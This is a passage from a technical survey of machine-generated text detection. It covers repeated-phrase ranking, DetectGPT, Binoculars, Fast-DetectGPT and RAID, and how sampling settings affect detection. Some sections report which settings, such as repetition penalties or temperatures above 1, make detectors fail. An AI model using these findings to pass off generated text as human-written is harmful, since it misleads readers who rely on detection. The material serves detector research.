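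Heavier truncation still affects word choice. Tay and colleagues generated news with Grover at $p=0.95$, 0.90 and 0.85. A linear classifier that ignored word order identified the setting 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they added human articles, classifiers recognised those with over 90% accuracy. That figure probably overstates how well simple classifiers recognise human writing, because the human articles all came from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the classifiers could have relied on their house styles.

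## Phrases repeated across thousands of documents

The detectors described so far judge one text at a time, and the strongest of them were trained on labelled samples from the same generator. Gallé and colleagues argued that neither condition fits the case that worried them most, a large volume of machine text pushing one opinion. Any single document matters little in that case, and whoever produces the text can retrain the model or change the sampling method. They therefore asked which documents a person should check first in a large collection suspected of containing much machine-generated text.

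One method relies on phrases that recur across documents, a trace that remains when word frequencies look human. The longer the phrases, the more their frequency in nucleus-sampled text differed from that in human writing.

### Super-maximal repeats

A super-maximal repeat is a string of characters that occurs more than once in a collection and is not part of any longer string that also occurs more than once. Take four invented documents of one sentence each:

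- He sat for the rest of the afternoon, alone.
- Nobody spoke for the rest of the afternoon.
- It rained for the rest of the afternoon and all night.
- She gave the rest of the money to her brother.

The words "the rest of the" occur in all four, but they are part of "for the rest of the afternoon", which occurs in three, so only the longer phrase is super-maximal.

This definition excludes the expressions a model repeats most often. If the same character follows two copies of a phrase, the phrase plus that character is a longer repeat, so the phrase itself doesn't count. No two copies of a super-maximal repeat can therefore have the same character before them or the same character after them. English text doesn't use enough different characters for a phrase with hundreds of copies to qualify. The phrases that qualify are long and unremarkable, with a few copies each, such as "they had nothing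 to do with".

Repeated phrases are easy to find with a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by the characters that follow it. This puts identical strings next to each other. The search took a few seconds even on the largest collection.

### From a weak clue to a ranking

The algorithm uses the repeats to guess labels, then trains classifiers on the guesses.

1. Pool all the documents and find every super-maximal repeat that has at least 20 characters and occurs at least three times.
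2. Draw 20 of these repeats at random.
3. Label every document that contains one of the 20 as machine text. At three documents per repeat, that makes 60.
4. Take the same number of documents as examples of human text.
5. Train a classifier on the two groups. Gallé and colleagues used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT.
6. Go back to step 2 and repeat, for 10 to 100 classifiers in all. Then add up their predictions for each document and sort the collection by the total.

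Although many of the guessed labels are wrong, the classifiers can still learn other features that the machine-written documents share, and so find machine text that contains none of the repeated phrases.

Step 4 had two versions. In the semi-supervised version, the researchers set aside 5% of the human texts and used those as the human examples. In the fully unsupervised version, they drew the examples at random from the collection, so about half of the "human" examples were machine-written.

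### What the experiment found

Gallé and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first two sentences of paragraphs from the 100 most-viewed books on Project Gutenberg and had it continue each paragraph. The books' own continuations served as the human text. The researchers used three model sizes (124, 355 and 774 million parameters), with either top-k sampling at $k=10$ or nucleus sampling at $p=0.8$, and cut every text to 300 characters, roughly 50 words. Each collection had 30,000 to 34,000 texts, half of them human, and no prompt appeared in both a human and a machine version.

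Precision here is the share of the top-ranked documents that were machine-written, and a random ranking would give 50%. With known human examples, precision over the first 5,000 documents was above 90% for GPT-2 Large's top-k text and above 80% for its nucleus text. Precision differed little between the two larger models.

The fully unsupervised version did worse. Precision stayed high for top-k text, but for GPT-2 Large's nucleus text it was around 80% in the first 100 documents and around 70% further down the list.

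The researchers also tried skipping the classifiers and simply flagging every document that contained a repeat.

| GPT-2 size | Nucleus: documents flagged | Nucleus: share machine-written | Top-k: documents flagged | Top-k: share machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5,745 | 60.3% | 9,095 | 75.0% |
| 355 million | 4,705 | 58.0% | 7,049 | 71.7% |
| 774 million | 4,856 | 57.6% | 7,208 | 71.3% |

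Because half the texts in the collections were human-written, these shares show how strongly a repeat by itself suggests machine generation. For the largest model, nucleus-sampled texts were about 1.4 times as likely as human texts to contain a qualifying repeat, and top-k texts were about 2.5 times as likely.

That difference probably explains why known human text helped so much. In the nucleus-sampling data, about 35 of 60 documents that contain a repeated phrase are machine-written, compared with 30 in a random draw of 60. An unsupervised classifier has to learn from this surplus of five documents, and it takes many such classifiers to average out the noise. For top-k text the surplus is about 13. When known human examples replace the random draw, the comparison set has no machine-written documents, so the difference for nucleus sampling grows from five to 35.

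### Where the method stops working

The method can't classify a document in isolation. No document in these collections contained more than one super-maximal repeat, and a human writer could have produced any of the phrases. One of the false alarms among the 25 documents ranked highest for nucleus sampling was a passage from *Moby-Dick*.

The method also needs a large share of machine text. If only a tenth of a collection came from GPT-2 Large with nucleus sampling, and the 1.4-to-1 ratio still held, about 13% of the flagged documents would be machine-written, against 10% in a random draw. The real figure would probably be lower, because fewer machine texts would have fewer phrases in common. Gallé and colleagues list the even split between human and machine text as a limitation, along with the reliance on exact copies, which misses phrases that differ by a word.

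Both settings truncate heavily. Ippolito and colleagues used $k=40$ and $p=0.96$, which keep far more of the distribution, so the precision figures may not carry over to those settings. Truncation is only part of the cause, because even untruncated sampling produced many more long repeats than appear in human writing.

Gallé and colleagues suggest that less varied text shares more phrases. This fits the ordering of top-k and nucleus sampling, but not untruncated text, which on average used more varied words than the human passages and still shared more phrases than they did. They also suggest that the model acts as a single author who wrote half of the collection, with habits that the prompt doesn't fully override, while the human half came from up to 100 different books. If this explanation is right, a novelist who had written half the collection might stand out in the same way, but the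 experiment had no such control.

### Estimating how much of a collection is machine-written

A collection can also yield an estimate of its machine-written share without a verdict on any document. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes this for peer reviews of scientific papers. The first step is to give a model the instructions that human reviewers received and collect its reviews. Older human reviews then supply a word distribution $P$, and the model's reviews supply a distribution $Q$. If a share $\alpha$ of the new collection came from the model, its words should follow the mixture

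$$(1-\alpha)\,P + \alpha\,Q$$

and the estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that makes the observed words most probable. With invented numbers, if a word appears in 1% of human reviews, 10% of the model's and 2.8% of the new ones, then $\alpha$ is 0.2. Unlike Gallé's method, this one requires known samples of both kinds.

Grouping also helps detection when the items aren't prose. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) tested how well scores assigned by language models acting as judges can be detected. On one dataset, the F-measure rose from 63.9% for single judgments to 85.0% for groups of 16.

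### Recurring phrases in current models

Later studies measured repeated phrases in newer models without running Gallé's detector, so they show whether the signal persists but not how well the ranking would work today.

The matched corpora in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) come closest to the original design. The researchers gave 13 models from five companies the first 500 words of each of 500 British texts and kept the rest of each text for comparison. The phrase "a testament to the" occurred 163 times per million words in the models' continuations and never in the human corpus. It appeared in the output of instruction-tuned models from several companies but was rare or absent in that of base models. The models generated some of the text at temperature 0, which probably raised the count.

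Models still match human word frequencies more closely than human phrase frequencies, as they did in 2021. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the frequency curves for single words look very similar for human and model-written corpora, but those for three- and four-word sequences diverge, with the most common sequences making up more of the model-written text. For four-word sequences, the fitted slope was nearly twice as steep for the models (−0.395 against −0.201).

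This regularity can also show up within a single document if it is long enough. Compression programs shorten a text by replacing repeated strings, so a text with more repetition shrinks more. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that model-written texts compress better than human ones and, unlike human texts, become more compressible as they get longer. Gallé's 300-character passages were too short to show such an effect.

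The most overused phrases differ by model. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compared 2,000 stories from Google's Gemma 3 12B with human fiction. With common function words removed, the sequence "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent in the model's stories. Lists of overused phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, found that style also differs by model. Across six recent models, the rate of contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words. Loops accounted for only 1.6% of the texts. These results support the single-author explanation and suggest that a collection written by many models would be harder to sort by shared phrases than one written by a single model.

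### Asking the same question many times

Repetition is much stronger when the prompt stays the same, and Gallé's experiment avoided reusing prompts. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for 20,000 stories, using five wordings of "write a story". At least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Fifty-six percent of Claude's stories had the same title. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

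More specific requests also produce repeated text. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave 18 models 112 tasks, such as writing a particular email or post, up to ten times each. They scored how often a model reused the same first five words, from 0 for never to 100 for always. The scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large, with a median of 48.7. At the median, the most common opening appeared in about 54% of a model's attempts at a task, compared with about 92% for Mistral Large. Removing greetings lowered the scores by less than 9 points. Every model used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in the same domain, so a measure of word variety would have made the models look less repetitive than people. The study had no human answers to the same tasks, and ten people declining the same discount might also begin with similar words.

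*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured how often names recur in stories that 20 models wrote in four languages. It used a form of Simpson's index, the chance that two characters drawn at random from the same set of stories have the same first name. When the models received no special instructions about names, this chance averaged 7.3%.

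Different companies' models also converge on the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions, with nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$ and a temperature of 1. They compared answers by embedding similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and was about 0.1 for answers to unrelated questions. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity between a model's own answers exceeded 0.8. Models from different companies also shared exact phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

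Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same question resemble each other anyway. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with genuinely different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. They mainly criticize the lack of human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) has since supplied some. In its plots for English, Japanese, Basque and Chinese, the models' answers form dense clumps, while human answers to the same prompts spread thinly over the same area.

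### Sampling or training?

In Gallé's experiment, top-k text shared more phrases than nucleus text. For current models, *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) lists the sampling method as one of several causes of uniform output and names post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, as the cause studies identify most consistently. When Jiang and colleagues switched to min-p sampling, whose cutoff moves with the probability of the top token, and raised the temperature to 2, 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

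Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness back further, to the base model. They trained a base model on about a thousand examples of following instructions, including one that compared time to a sandwich. Asked for a metaphor about time, it still used a river in 48% of its answers, and it took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change that. Base models also converged on particular answers under certain prompts. The phrase "a testament to the" doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because base models hardly used it. Recurring ideas may come from the original training and stock wording from the later stage, but these experiments tested metaphors and did not follow particular phrases through training.

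## Probability-based detectors tested on 37 sampling settings

Counting shared phrases takes thousands of documents, but a zero-shot detector can classify a single text. OpenAI's 2019 zero-shot detector, which applied a threshold to a text's total probability, worked well on top-k text but not on untruncated text. Later zero-shot detectors use better scores but still assume that machine text is more predictable than human text.

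### Rewriting a text and scoring it again

Mitchell and colleagues built DetectGPT on an observation about small rewrites. If a model generated a passage, changing a few words usually lowers the probability that the model gives it. The same kind of change to a human passage may lower the probability or raise it. DetectGPT makes its changes with T5, a model that fills in blanks. T5 replaces random two-word spans until 15% of the words are new, and does this up to 100 times to produce rewrites $\tilde{x}_1 \dots \tilde{x}_m$. The score starts from the average drop in log probability

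$$d(x) = \log P(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(\tilde{x}_j)$$

and divides it by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities. Suppose a machine passage has a log probability of −200 and its four rewrites have −212, −215, −210 and −213. The drop is 12.5, or 6 standard deviations. For a human passage at −260 with rewrites at −258, −264, −259 and −261, the drop is 0.5, or 0.2 standard deviations.

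Mitchell and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Each model continued the first 30 tokens of a human text, and the detector used the generating model's own probabilities. They sampled first without truncation, then with the two settings from the GPT-2 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC of DetectGPT and of a simple threshold on average log probability.

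| Detector | Texts | Untruncated | Top-k, $k=40$ | Nucleus, $p=0.96$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | News | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Average log probability | Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Average log probability | Stories | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| DetectGPT | News | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DetectGPT | Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| DetectGPT | Stories | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

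Truncation made detection easier or left it unchanged in every row. The gain was larger for the simple threshold, which depends directly on how predictable the text is.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, found the same for almost all the zero-shot methods they tried, including two of their own. One of these, called LRR, needs no rewrites. It divides the text's total log probability by the total log rank of its tokens and drops the minus sign:

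$$\text{LRR}(x) = -\frac{\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid c_i)}{\sum_i \log \text{rank}(x_i \mid c_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is everything before token $i$. Machine text tends to have a higher ratio than human text. The other method, NPR, compares the log rank of a text with that of its rewrites, much as DetectGPT compares probabilities.

The truncation results average four models and the main results average seven, so the comparison here uses only the four models common to both. On news, the log-probability threshold had an AUROC of 0.79 for untruncated text, 0.82 for top-k and 0.87 for nucleus. LRR rose from 0.85 to 0.89 for top-k and 0.88 for nucleus, while DetectGPT changed little, from 0.911 to 0.913 and 0.927 respectively. One of the four models, LLaMA-13B, was much harder to detect than the others. On its untruncated Wikipedia-style text, DetectGPT scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

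Both studies found that a log-probability threshold detects nucleus text more easily than top-k text. This is puzzling, since Holtzman and colleagues had found GPT-2's top-k text at $k=40$ to be about twice as predictable as its nucleus text. One possible reason is that newer models are more often nearly certain of the next token. Top-k sampling at 40 then still allows dozens of very improbable tokens, which nucleus sampling excludes, and drawing one of them greatly lowers the text's log probability.

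Lowering the temperature helped the simple detector even more. In Su and colleagues' tests, its AUROC rose from 0.81 at temperature 1 to 0.99 at 0.5. DetectGPT's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.86, and it takes at least 50 times as long to run.

### Binoculars: predictable compared with what?

Besides being sensitive to the sampling method, a perplexity threshold can fail because the detector doesn't have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text. The pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysics" is unremarkable given the request but very unlikely without it.

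Binoculars therefore divides the surprise of the actual text by the surprise that a language model would be expected to produce in the same contexts. It uses two closely related models with the same vocabulary, a scoring model $q$ and a second model $r$:

$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_{i} \log q(x_i \mid c_i)}{-\sum_{i} \sum_{v \in V} r(v \mid c_i) \log q(v \mid c_i)}$$

The numerator is the text's total surprise under $q$, which is its log perplexity times its length. Each term in the denominator is the average surprise under $q$ when the next token is sampled from $r$ without truncation. Hans and colleagues call this the cross-perplexity. Binoculars labels a text as machine-written when its score is low, meaning that the text is more predictable than expected from its contexts.

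An example with two identical models shows the effect of the division. In a flat context, ten words each have a probability of 0.1. In a peaked context, one word has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1. Choosing a word with a probability of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.30 (in natural logarithms) in both contexts, but the expected surprise is 2.30 in the flat context and 0.33 in the peaked one. Dividing the surprise by the expected surprise therefore gives 1 in the flat context and about 7 in the peaked one.

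The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-generated. Without training on any ChatGPT text, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts across several kinds of document while wrongly flagging 1 human text in 10,000.

If a long text were sampled from $r$ without truncation, the formula's numerator and denominator would be equal on average, and its score would be close to 1 whatever its topic. Human texts also average about 1. Truncation and low temperatures favour likely tokens and push the score below 1, while high temperatures push it above 1. Binoculars should therefore work best on heavily truncated text and fail on text that is too random, which would score higher than human text.

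Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars gave the United States Constitution, which language models have largely memorised, a score of 0.76 and so classified it as machine-written. It did the same with two more of the eleven famous texts they tried. Sequences of random tokens scored about 1.35, which Binoculars confidently classified as human. Hans and colleagues considered this reasonable because a trained model would almost never produce such a sequence, but it would at a high enough temperature.

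Like DetectGPT, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) compares a text with its alternatives, but it draws the alternative tokens directly from a language model instead of rewriting the text. Like Binoculars, it compares the text's surprise with the expected surprise, but it subtracts the expected value instead of dividing by it. It estimates that value from random draws and scales the result by their spread. Fast-DetectGPT was 340 times faster than DetectGPT and raised the AUROC from 0.955 to 0.989 when the detector had the generating model's probabilities.

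### Why nucleus text was hard in 2019 and easy in 2023

The 2023 results seem to contradict the experiments on the news generator Grover, in which detectors did worst on nucleus text with $p$ at roughly 0.92 to 0.98 and better on untruncated text. Much of the disagreement comes from the type of detector. Zellers and colleagues trained classifiers, which can learn any regularity that separates two sets of examples, including the way untruncated articles drift towards less predictable wording.

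A zero-shot score always rates more predictable text as more likely to be machine-generated. Without truncation, machine text drifts towards the human range of predictability and sometimes past it, which makes the score less accurate. Truncation stops this drift and improves detection.

The word-count tests on GPT-2 text compared nucleus sampling with top-k at $k=40$, and nucleus text was much harder to detect. Mitchell and colleagues and Su and colleagues instead compared both methods with untruncated sampling. In the same experiment, nucleus text can be harder to detect than top-k text and easier to detect than untruncated text. BERT's accuracy on GPT-2 text followed this order, but its AUROC did not.

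The value of $p$ only partly explains the results, since both 2023 studies used 0.96, which lies inside Grover's hard range. Lower values do matter, and the studies all report that heavy truncation makes text easier to detect. Testing many settings on one model can separate the effect of the amount of truncation from the effect of the method.

### One model, 37 settings

Dubois and colleagues ran such a test with 2,000 human texts and their prompts from *RAID*, a benchmark published by Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024). Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, answered each prompt 37 times, once with untruncated sampling and 36 times with six methods at six settings each. This produced 74,000 machine texts of up to 512 tokens.

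The six methods were temperature, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling, a repetition penalty, typical sampling and eta sampling. The last two truncate the distribution, as top-k and nucleus sampling do. Typical sampling keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the entropy of the prediction, so it can exclude even the most probable token. Eta sampling keeps every token above a minimum probability and lowers that minimum when the prediction is spread out.

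The test conditions favoured the detectors. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both used Llama-3.2-3B, the model that had written the texts, together with its instruction-tuned version, so a mismatch between the generating and scoring models can't explain any failure here.

Dubois and colleagues measured the texts' word variety in several ways, including Simpson's index and MTLD. Simpson's index rises as a text's vocabulary becomes more concentrated. MTLD is the average number of tokens it takes for the ratio of different words to total words to fall below 0.72, so repetitive text has a low MTLD. The table lists ten settings and the human texts, from highest to lowest Simpson's index.

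| Text | MTLD | Simpson's index | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, $p=0.3$ | 24.0 | 1.01% | 0.994 | 0.953 |
| Top-k, $k=10$ | 51.0 | 0.79% | 0.992 | 0.920 |
| Top-k, $k=20$ | 63.6 | 0.76% | 0.983 | 0.904 |
| Nucleus, $p=0.9$ | 69.8 | 0.74% | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Top-k, $k=50$ | 75.7 | 0.71% | 0.954 | 0.866 |
| **Human writing** | 94.6 | 0.66% | | |
| Eta sampling, 0.0001 | 93.5 | 0.65% | 0.767 | 0.780 |
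| Top-k, $k=1000$ | 102.5 | 0.62% | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Repetition penalty, 1.05 | 428.2 | 0.31% | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 0.22% | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Repetition penalty, 1.20 | 4,373.6 | 0.04% | 0.016 | 0.477 |

Binoculars' AUROC falls steadily down the table as common words make up less of the text. Raising $k$ from 10 to 1,000 took the detector from nearly perfect to not much better than guessing. Across all the settings, its AUROC had a correlation of 0.97 with Simpson's index. The sampling method hardly matters apart from its effect on vocabulary concentration. For example, nucleus sampling at 0.9 falls between top-k at 20 and top-k at 50 in both vocabulary concentration and AUROC.

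Word statistics came closest to human writing with eta sampling at 0.0001, untruncated sampling, top-k at 100, and nucleus and typical sampling at 0.95. Binoculars still reached 0.92 for top-k at 100 and 0.87 for typical sampling at 0.95, so human-like word variety alone does not make a text undetectable.

DNA-GPT did worse. It has a model rewrite part of a text and counts the phrases that the original and the rewrite share. Its AUROC was 0.94 for nucleus sampling at p = 0.3 but 0.49 at p = 0.9. Dubois and colleagues caution that they used it far from its intended setting, ChatGPT's output.

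### Too little repetition

Before a model turns its output into probabilities, each token has a raw score $s$, and the probability is proportional to $e^{s}$. A repetition penalty divides the score of every token that the text has already used by a number $\theta$ above 1:

$$P_\theta(x \mid c) \propto \begin{cases} e^{s(x)/\theta} & \text{if } x \text{ has already appeared} \\ e^{s(x)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

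Software usually multiplies negative scores by $\theta$, because dividing them would raise the token's probability. Dubois and colleagues' printed formula raises the probability to the power $1/\theta$, which would make tokens that have already appeared more likely. Their texts were generated with Hugging Face's library and clearly repeat less, so the error is probably only in the formula.

Since the penalty works on raw scores, a small value can have a large effect. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 20 and 18, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first token has already appeared, a penalty of 1.05 lowers its probability to 0.74, and a penalty of 1.2 lowers it to 0.21. The usual implementation penalises every earlier token, including "the", "of" and the comma, which appear many times on any normal page of English.

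With a repetition penalty of 1.05, MTLD, which estimates how many words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, rose to 428.2, against 94.6 for human writing. The average text in the group had only 396 tokens, so many texts must have ended before their vocabulary became as repetitive as that of an ordinary human paragraph. Simpson's index fell to half the human value. Grammar and topic require writers to repeat some words, so too little repetition is as abnormal as too much.

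Binoculars' AUROC of 0.07 on these texts means that it scored a penalised text as more human than a human text about 93% of the time. The second threshold that Dubois and colleagues suggest would catch many of these texts. But a detector allowed to wrongly flag 5% of human texts would have to split that 5% between the two ends of the score range, so the lower threshold would catch fewer ordinary machine texts.

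Fast-DetectGPT's 0.44 is a worse result than 0.07 because the scores of human and machine texts overlap almost completely, so no threshold or pair of thresholds can separate them. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Fast-DetectGPT's estimated expectation handles improbable words less well than the full calculation in Binoculars.

A second threshold would not make Binoculars work at every setting. Its AUROC was 0.945 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.020 at 1.1. Somewhere between these temperatures, close to untruncated sampling, the ranking of human and machine texts reverses, and their scores must largely overlap there. The published AUROC table omits a temperature of exactly 1.

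### What entropy has to do with it

Dubois and colleagues correlated the detectors' AUROC with several measurements of the texts to find out which property of a setting makes detection harder. The average entropy of the scoring model's predictions had the strongest correlation, at −0.91 for Binoculars and −0.94 for Fast-DetectGPT, so both detectors did worse where the predictions were more spread out.

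Perplexity and entropy were both closely tied to detection across the sampling settings, with rank correlations of −0.94 and −0.98 with Binoculars' AUROC. Dubois and colleagues take perplexity's linear correlation of only −0.46 as a sign that it is not the best predictor of detection. That figure is misleadingly low because average perplexity ranged from 2.6 to over 14,000, and a few extreme values distort a linear correlation.

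The AUROC had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how far a sampling method changed the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling at 0.3 changes the probabilities greatly and is very easy to detect. How easily text is detected depends on whether the change makes it more or less predictable.

A likely cause is the one that made Grover's articles drift, where one odd word made another more likely. Low temperatures have the opposite effect. Su and colleagues used high entropy as a sign of machine text and got an AUROC of 0.52 at a temperature of 1 but 0.26 at 0.5, so predictions on low-temperature text were usually more certain than those on human text.

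Detection was also worse when the two models inside the detectors disagreed more (correlation −0.85 for Binoculars). Dubois and colleagues explain that a large disagreement makes the detectors more likely to classify a text as human. The Binoculars formula does not quite support this. If $r$ moves away from $q$ while everything else stays the same, the denominator grows and the score falls, which makes a text look more like a machine's. The disagreement is probably a by-product of strange contexts, in which the surprise of the actual tokens rises even faster than the expected surprise.

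The researchers tried to repair the detectors by replacing $q$ with an average of the distributions under all 37 settings. This gave small gains for ordinary settings, such as 0.680 instead of 0.636 for top-k sampling with $k = 1{,}000$. It did not help with the repetition penalty or with temperatures above 1.

### Trained classifiers on the same texts

Dubois and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, using human texts and the output of one sampling setting for each, and tested every classifier on all the other settings. The table gives average accuracy by method. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

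| Trained on | Top-k | Nucleus | Untruncated | Repetition penalty | Temperature above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 95% | 95% | 89% | 76% | 68% |
| Nucleus | 89% | 93% | 77% | 65% | 61% |
| Untruncated | 92% | 87% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Repetition penalty | 60% | 57% | 70% | 96% | 98% |
| A mixture of all settings | 95% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 98% |

Classifiers trained on text generated with a repetition penalty did poorly on truncated text, and vice versa. Untruncated text was the best single source of training examples, perhaps because it lies between the two groups.

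Training on top-k text worked far better here than in 2019, when a BERT classifier trained on GPT-2's top-k text scored 57% on nucleus text and OpenAI's RoBERTa detector scored 73%, compared with 95% here. In 2025, top-k text also replaced nucleus text as the training data that transferred better.

The different ranges of settings probably explain the change of direction. In 2019, nucleus sampling used $p=0.96$, or values from 0.8 to 1, which truncated lightly compared with $k=40$. Dubois and colleagues used $p$ from 0.3 to 0.95 and $k$ from 10 to 1,000, and their top-k texts were on average closer to human writing than their nucleus texts. In both years, classifiers trained on lighter truncation transferred better to heavier truncation than the reverse, because a classifier trained only on text that crudely overuses common words misses subtler overuse.

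The classifiers may also have scored well on every sampling method by recognising the sources of the human texts, since they all trained on the same human texts and the human test texts came from the same sources. Dubois and colleagues checked the mixed classifier by replacing the BBC articles among the human test texts with news articles from other outlets. Its accuracy fell from at least 95% on every method to 72% on average. If half the texts in that test were human and the classifier still caught nearly all the machine texts, it must have flagged about half of the new human articles as machine-generated. Only about a tenth of the training texts were news.

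Mixed training therefore solved the problem of unfamiliar sampling settings in this experiment, but the detectors still misclassified text by unfamiliar human writers, an error that does more harm to innocent people.

### Four settings, eleven models

RAID, the source of the human texts, tests fewer settings on many more models. It contains over 6 million texts from 11 models in 8 genres, including poems, recipes and film reviews. Dugan and colleagues generated the open models' texts by greedy decoding or untruncated sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty of 1.2. They ran 12 existing detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the human texts.

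The commercial detectors caught 90% of texts from greedy decoding but 44% of those from untruncated sampling with the penalty. Free classifiers trained on labelled text caught 84% and 34%, and detectors that compute a score from a model's probabilities caught 89% and 20%. Detection rates for the other two settings fell in between, at 51% to 70%.

Individual results varied much more than the averages. On news articles, Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding but only 0.1% of those that the open model Mistral 7B wrote with untruncated sampling and the penalty. A detector guessing at random would catch 5% at this threshold, so the 0.1% rate is another case of reversed scores, which an upper threshold might catch.

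RAID also includes pairs of base models and chat models, which developers trained further to answer requests. The table gives the share of machine-generated texts detected, averaged over all genres and all four settings.

| Detector | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, chat | MPT-30B, base | MPT-30B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 62.3% | 91.7% | 45.2% | 70.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 58.2% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% |
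| GPTZero (commercial) | 28.9% | 95.6% | 24.8% | 85.9% |
| Originality (commercial) | 71.0% | 95.5% | 58.1% | 76.2% |

Dugan and colleagues found chat models easier to detect than base models in almost every comparison. The chat models' text was also more predictable. With LLaMA 7B as the scoring model, average perplexity was 9.1 for human writing, 7.7 for text from Mistral's base model and 4.3 for text from its chat version. Chat training seems to narrow a model's choices before any sampling rule applies. Since most people use chat models, Dubois and colleagues' results for a base model probably exaggerate how often changing the sampling settings would defeat a detector in everyday use.

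Comparisons between open and closed models in RAID need more care because closed models such as GPT-4 do not offer the repetition penalty. Their averages therefore cover only the two easier settings, which explains some of the detectors' apparent advantage on GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

Detectors trained on RAID have since done much better. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a 2025 competition, nine teams entered 23 detectors, and several caught over 99% of the machine texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the human texts. Every genre and model in the competition appeared in the training data, so the result does not show how well the detectors handle new sources of human writing, the weak point in Dubois and colleagues' test.

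### A 2026 detector trained on four presets

Later developers have also varied the sampling settings in their training data. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, generated 1.9 billion tokens with 21 models and picked one of four sampling presets at random for each batch.

| Setting | Deterministic | Balanced | Creative | Highly creative |
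|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Nucleus, $p$ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Top-k, $k$ | no limit | 100 | 50 | 30 |

They cleaned up texts with repeated phrases or long runs of blank space, so loops were probably not a major cue. They then trained a small classification layer on top of each of 16 existing language models to label every token as human or machine. The best of these detectors, built on Microsoft's Phi-4, correctly labeled 99.6% of tokens in a 100-million-token test set. An open detector that ranked fifth on RAID's public leaderboard correctly classified 88.0% of the same texts, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one counts tokens and the other whole texts.

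Gromadzki and colleagues also tested the old argument that a generator is the best detector of its own text. They trained 20 models to recognise their own output, added a detector for the one closed model, and labelled a text as machine-written if any of the 21 detectors flagged it. This combination caught 98.8% of machine texts but was only 71.3% accurate overall, because with so many detectors, at least one often flagged a human text. A single detector trained on all the models did far better.

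They warn that their near-perfect accuracy may partly reflect the controlled way they produced the data. The four presets also limit the test, because all of them either truncate or use greedy decoding, and none raises the temperature above 1 or adds a repetition penalty. The machine texts should therefore all be more predictable than human writing. They report no results for separate presets and tested none of the settings that reversed Binoculars' scores.

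## How often human writers choose words that truncated sampling cannot produce

A detector can use the absence of unlikely words only if people write such words fairly often. Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, estimated this frequency from the nucleus threshold $p$ alone. Garcés Arias and colleagues instead counted the tokens in human texts that a truncated sampler could not have produced.

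### The exclusion rate

To get this count, a language model reads a human text from left to right. At each position the researchers work out which tokens the sampling rule would keep, given the human words so far, and check whether the writer's actual next token is among them. If $K_i$ is the kept set at position $i$ of a text with $n$ tokens, then

$$\text{exclusion rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i \notin K_i]$$

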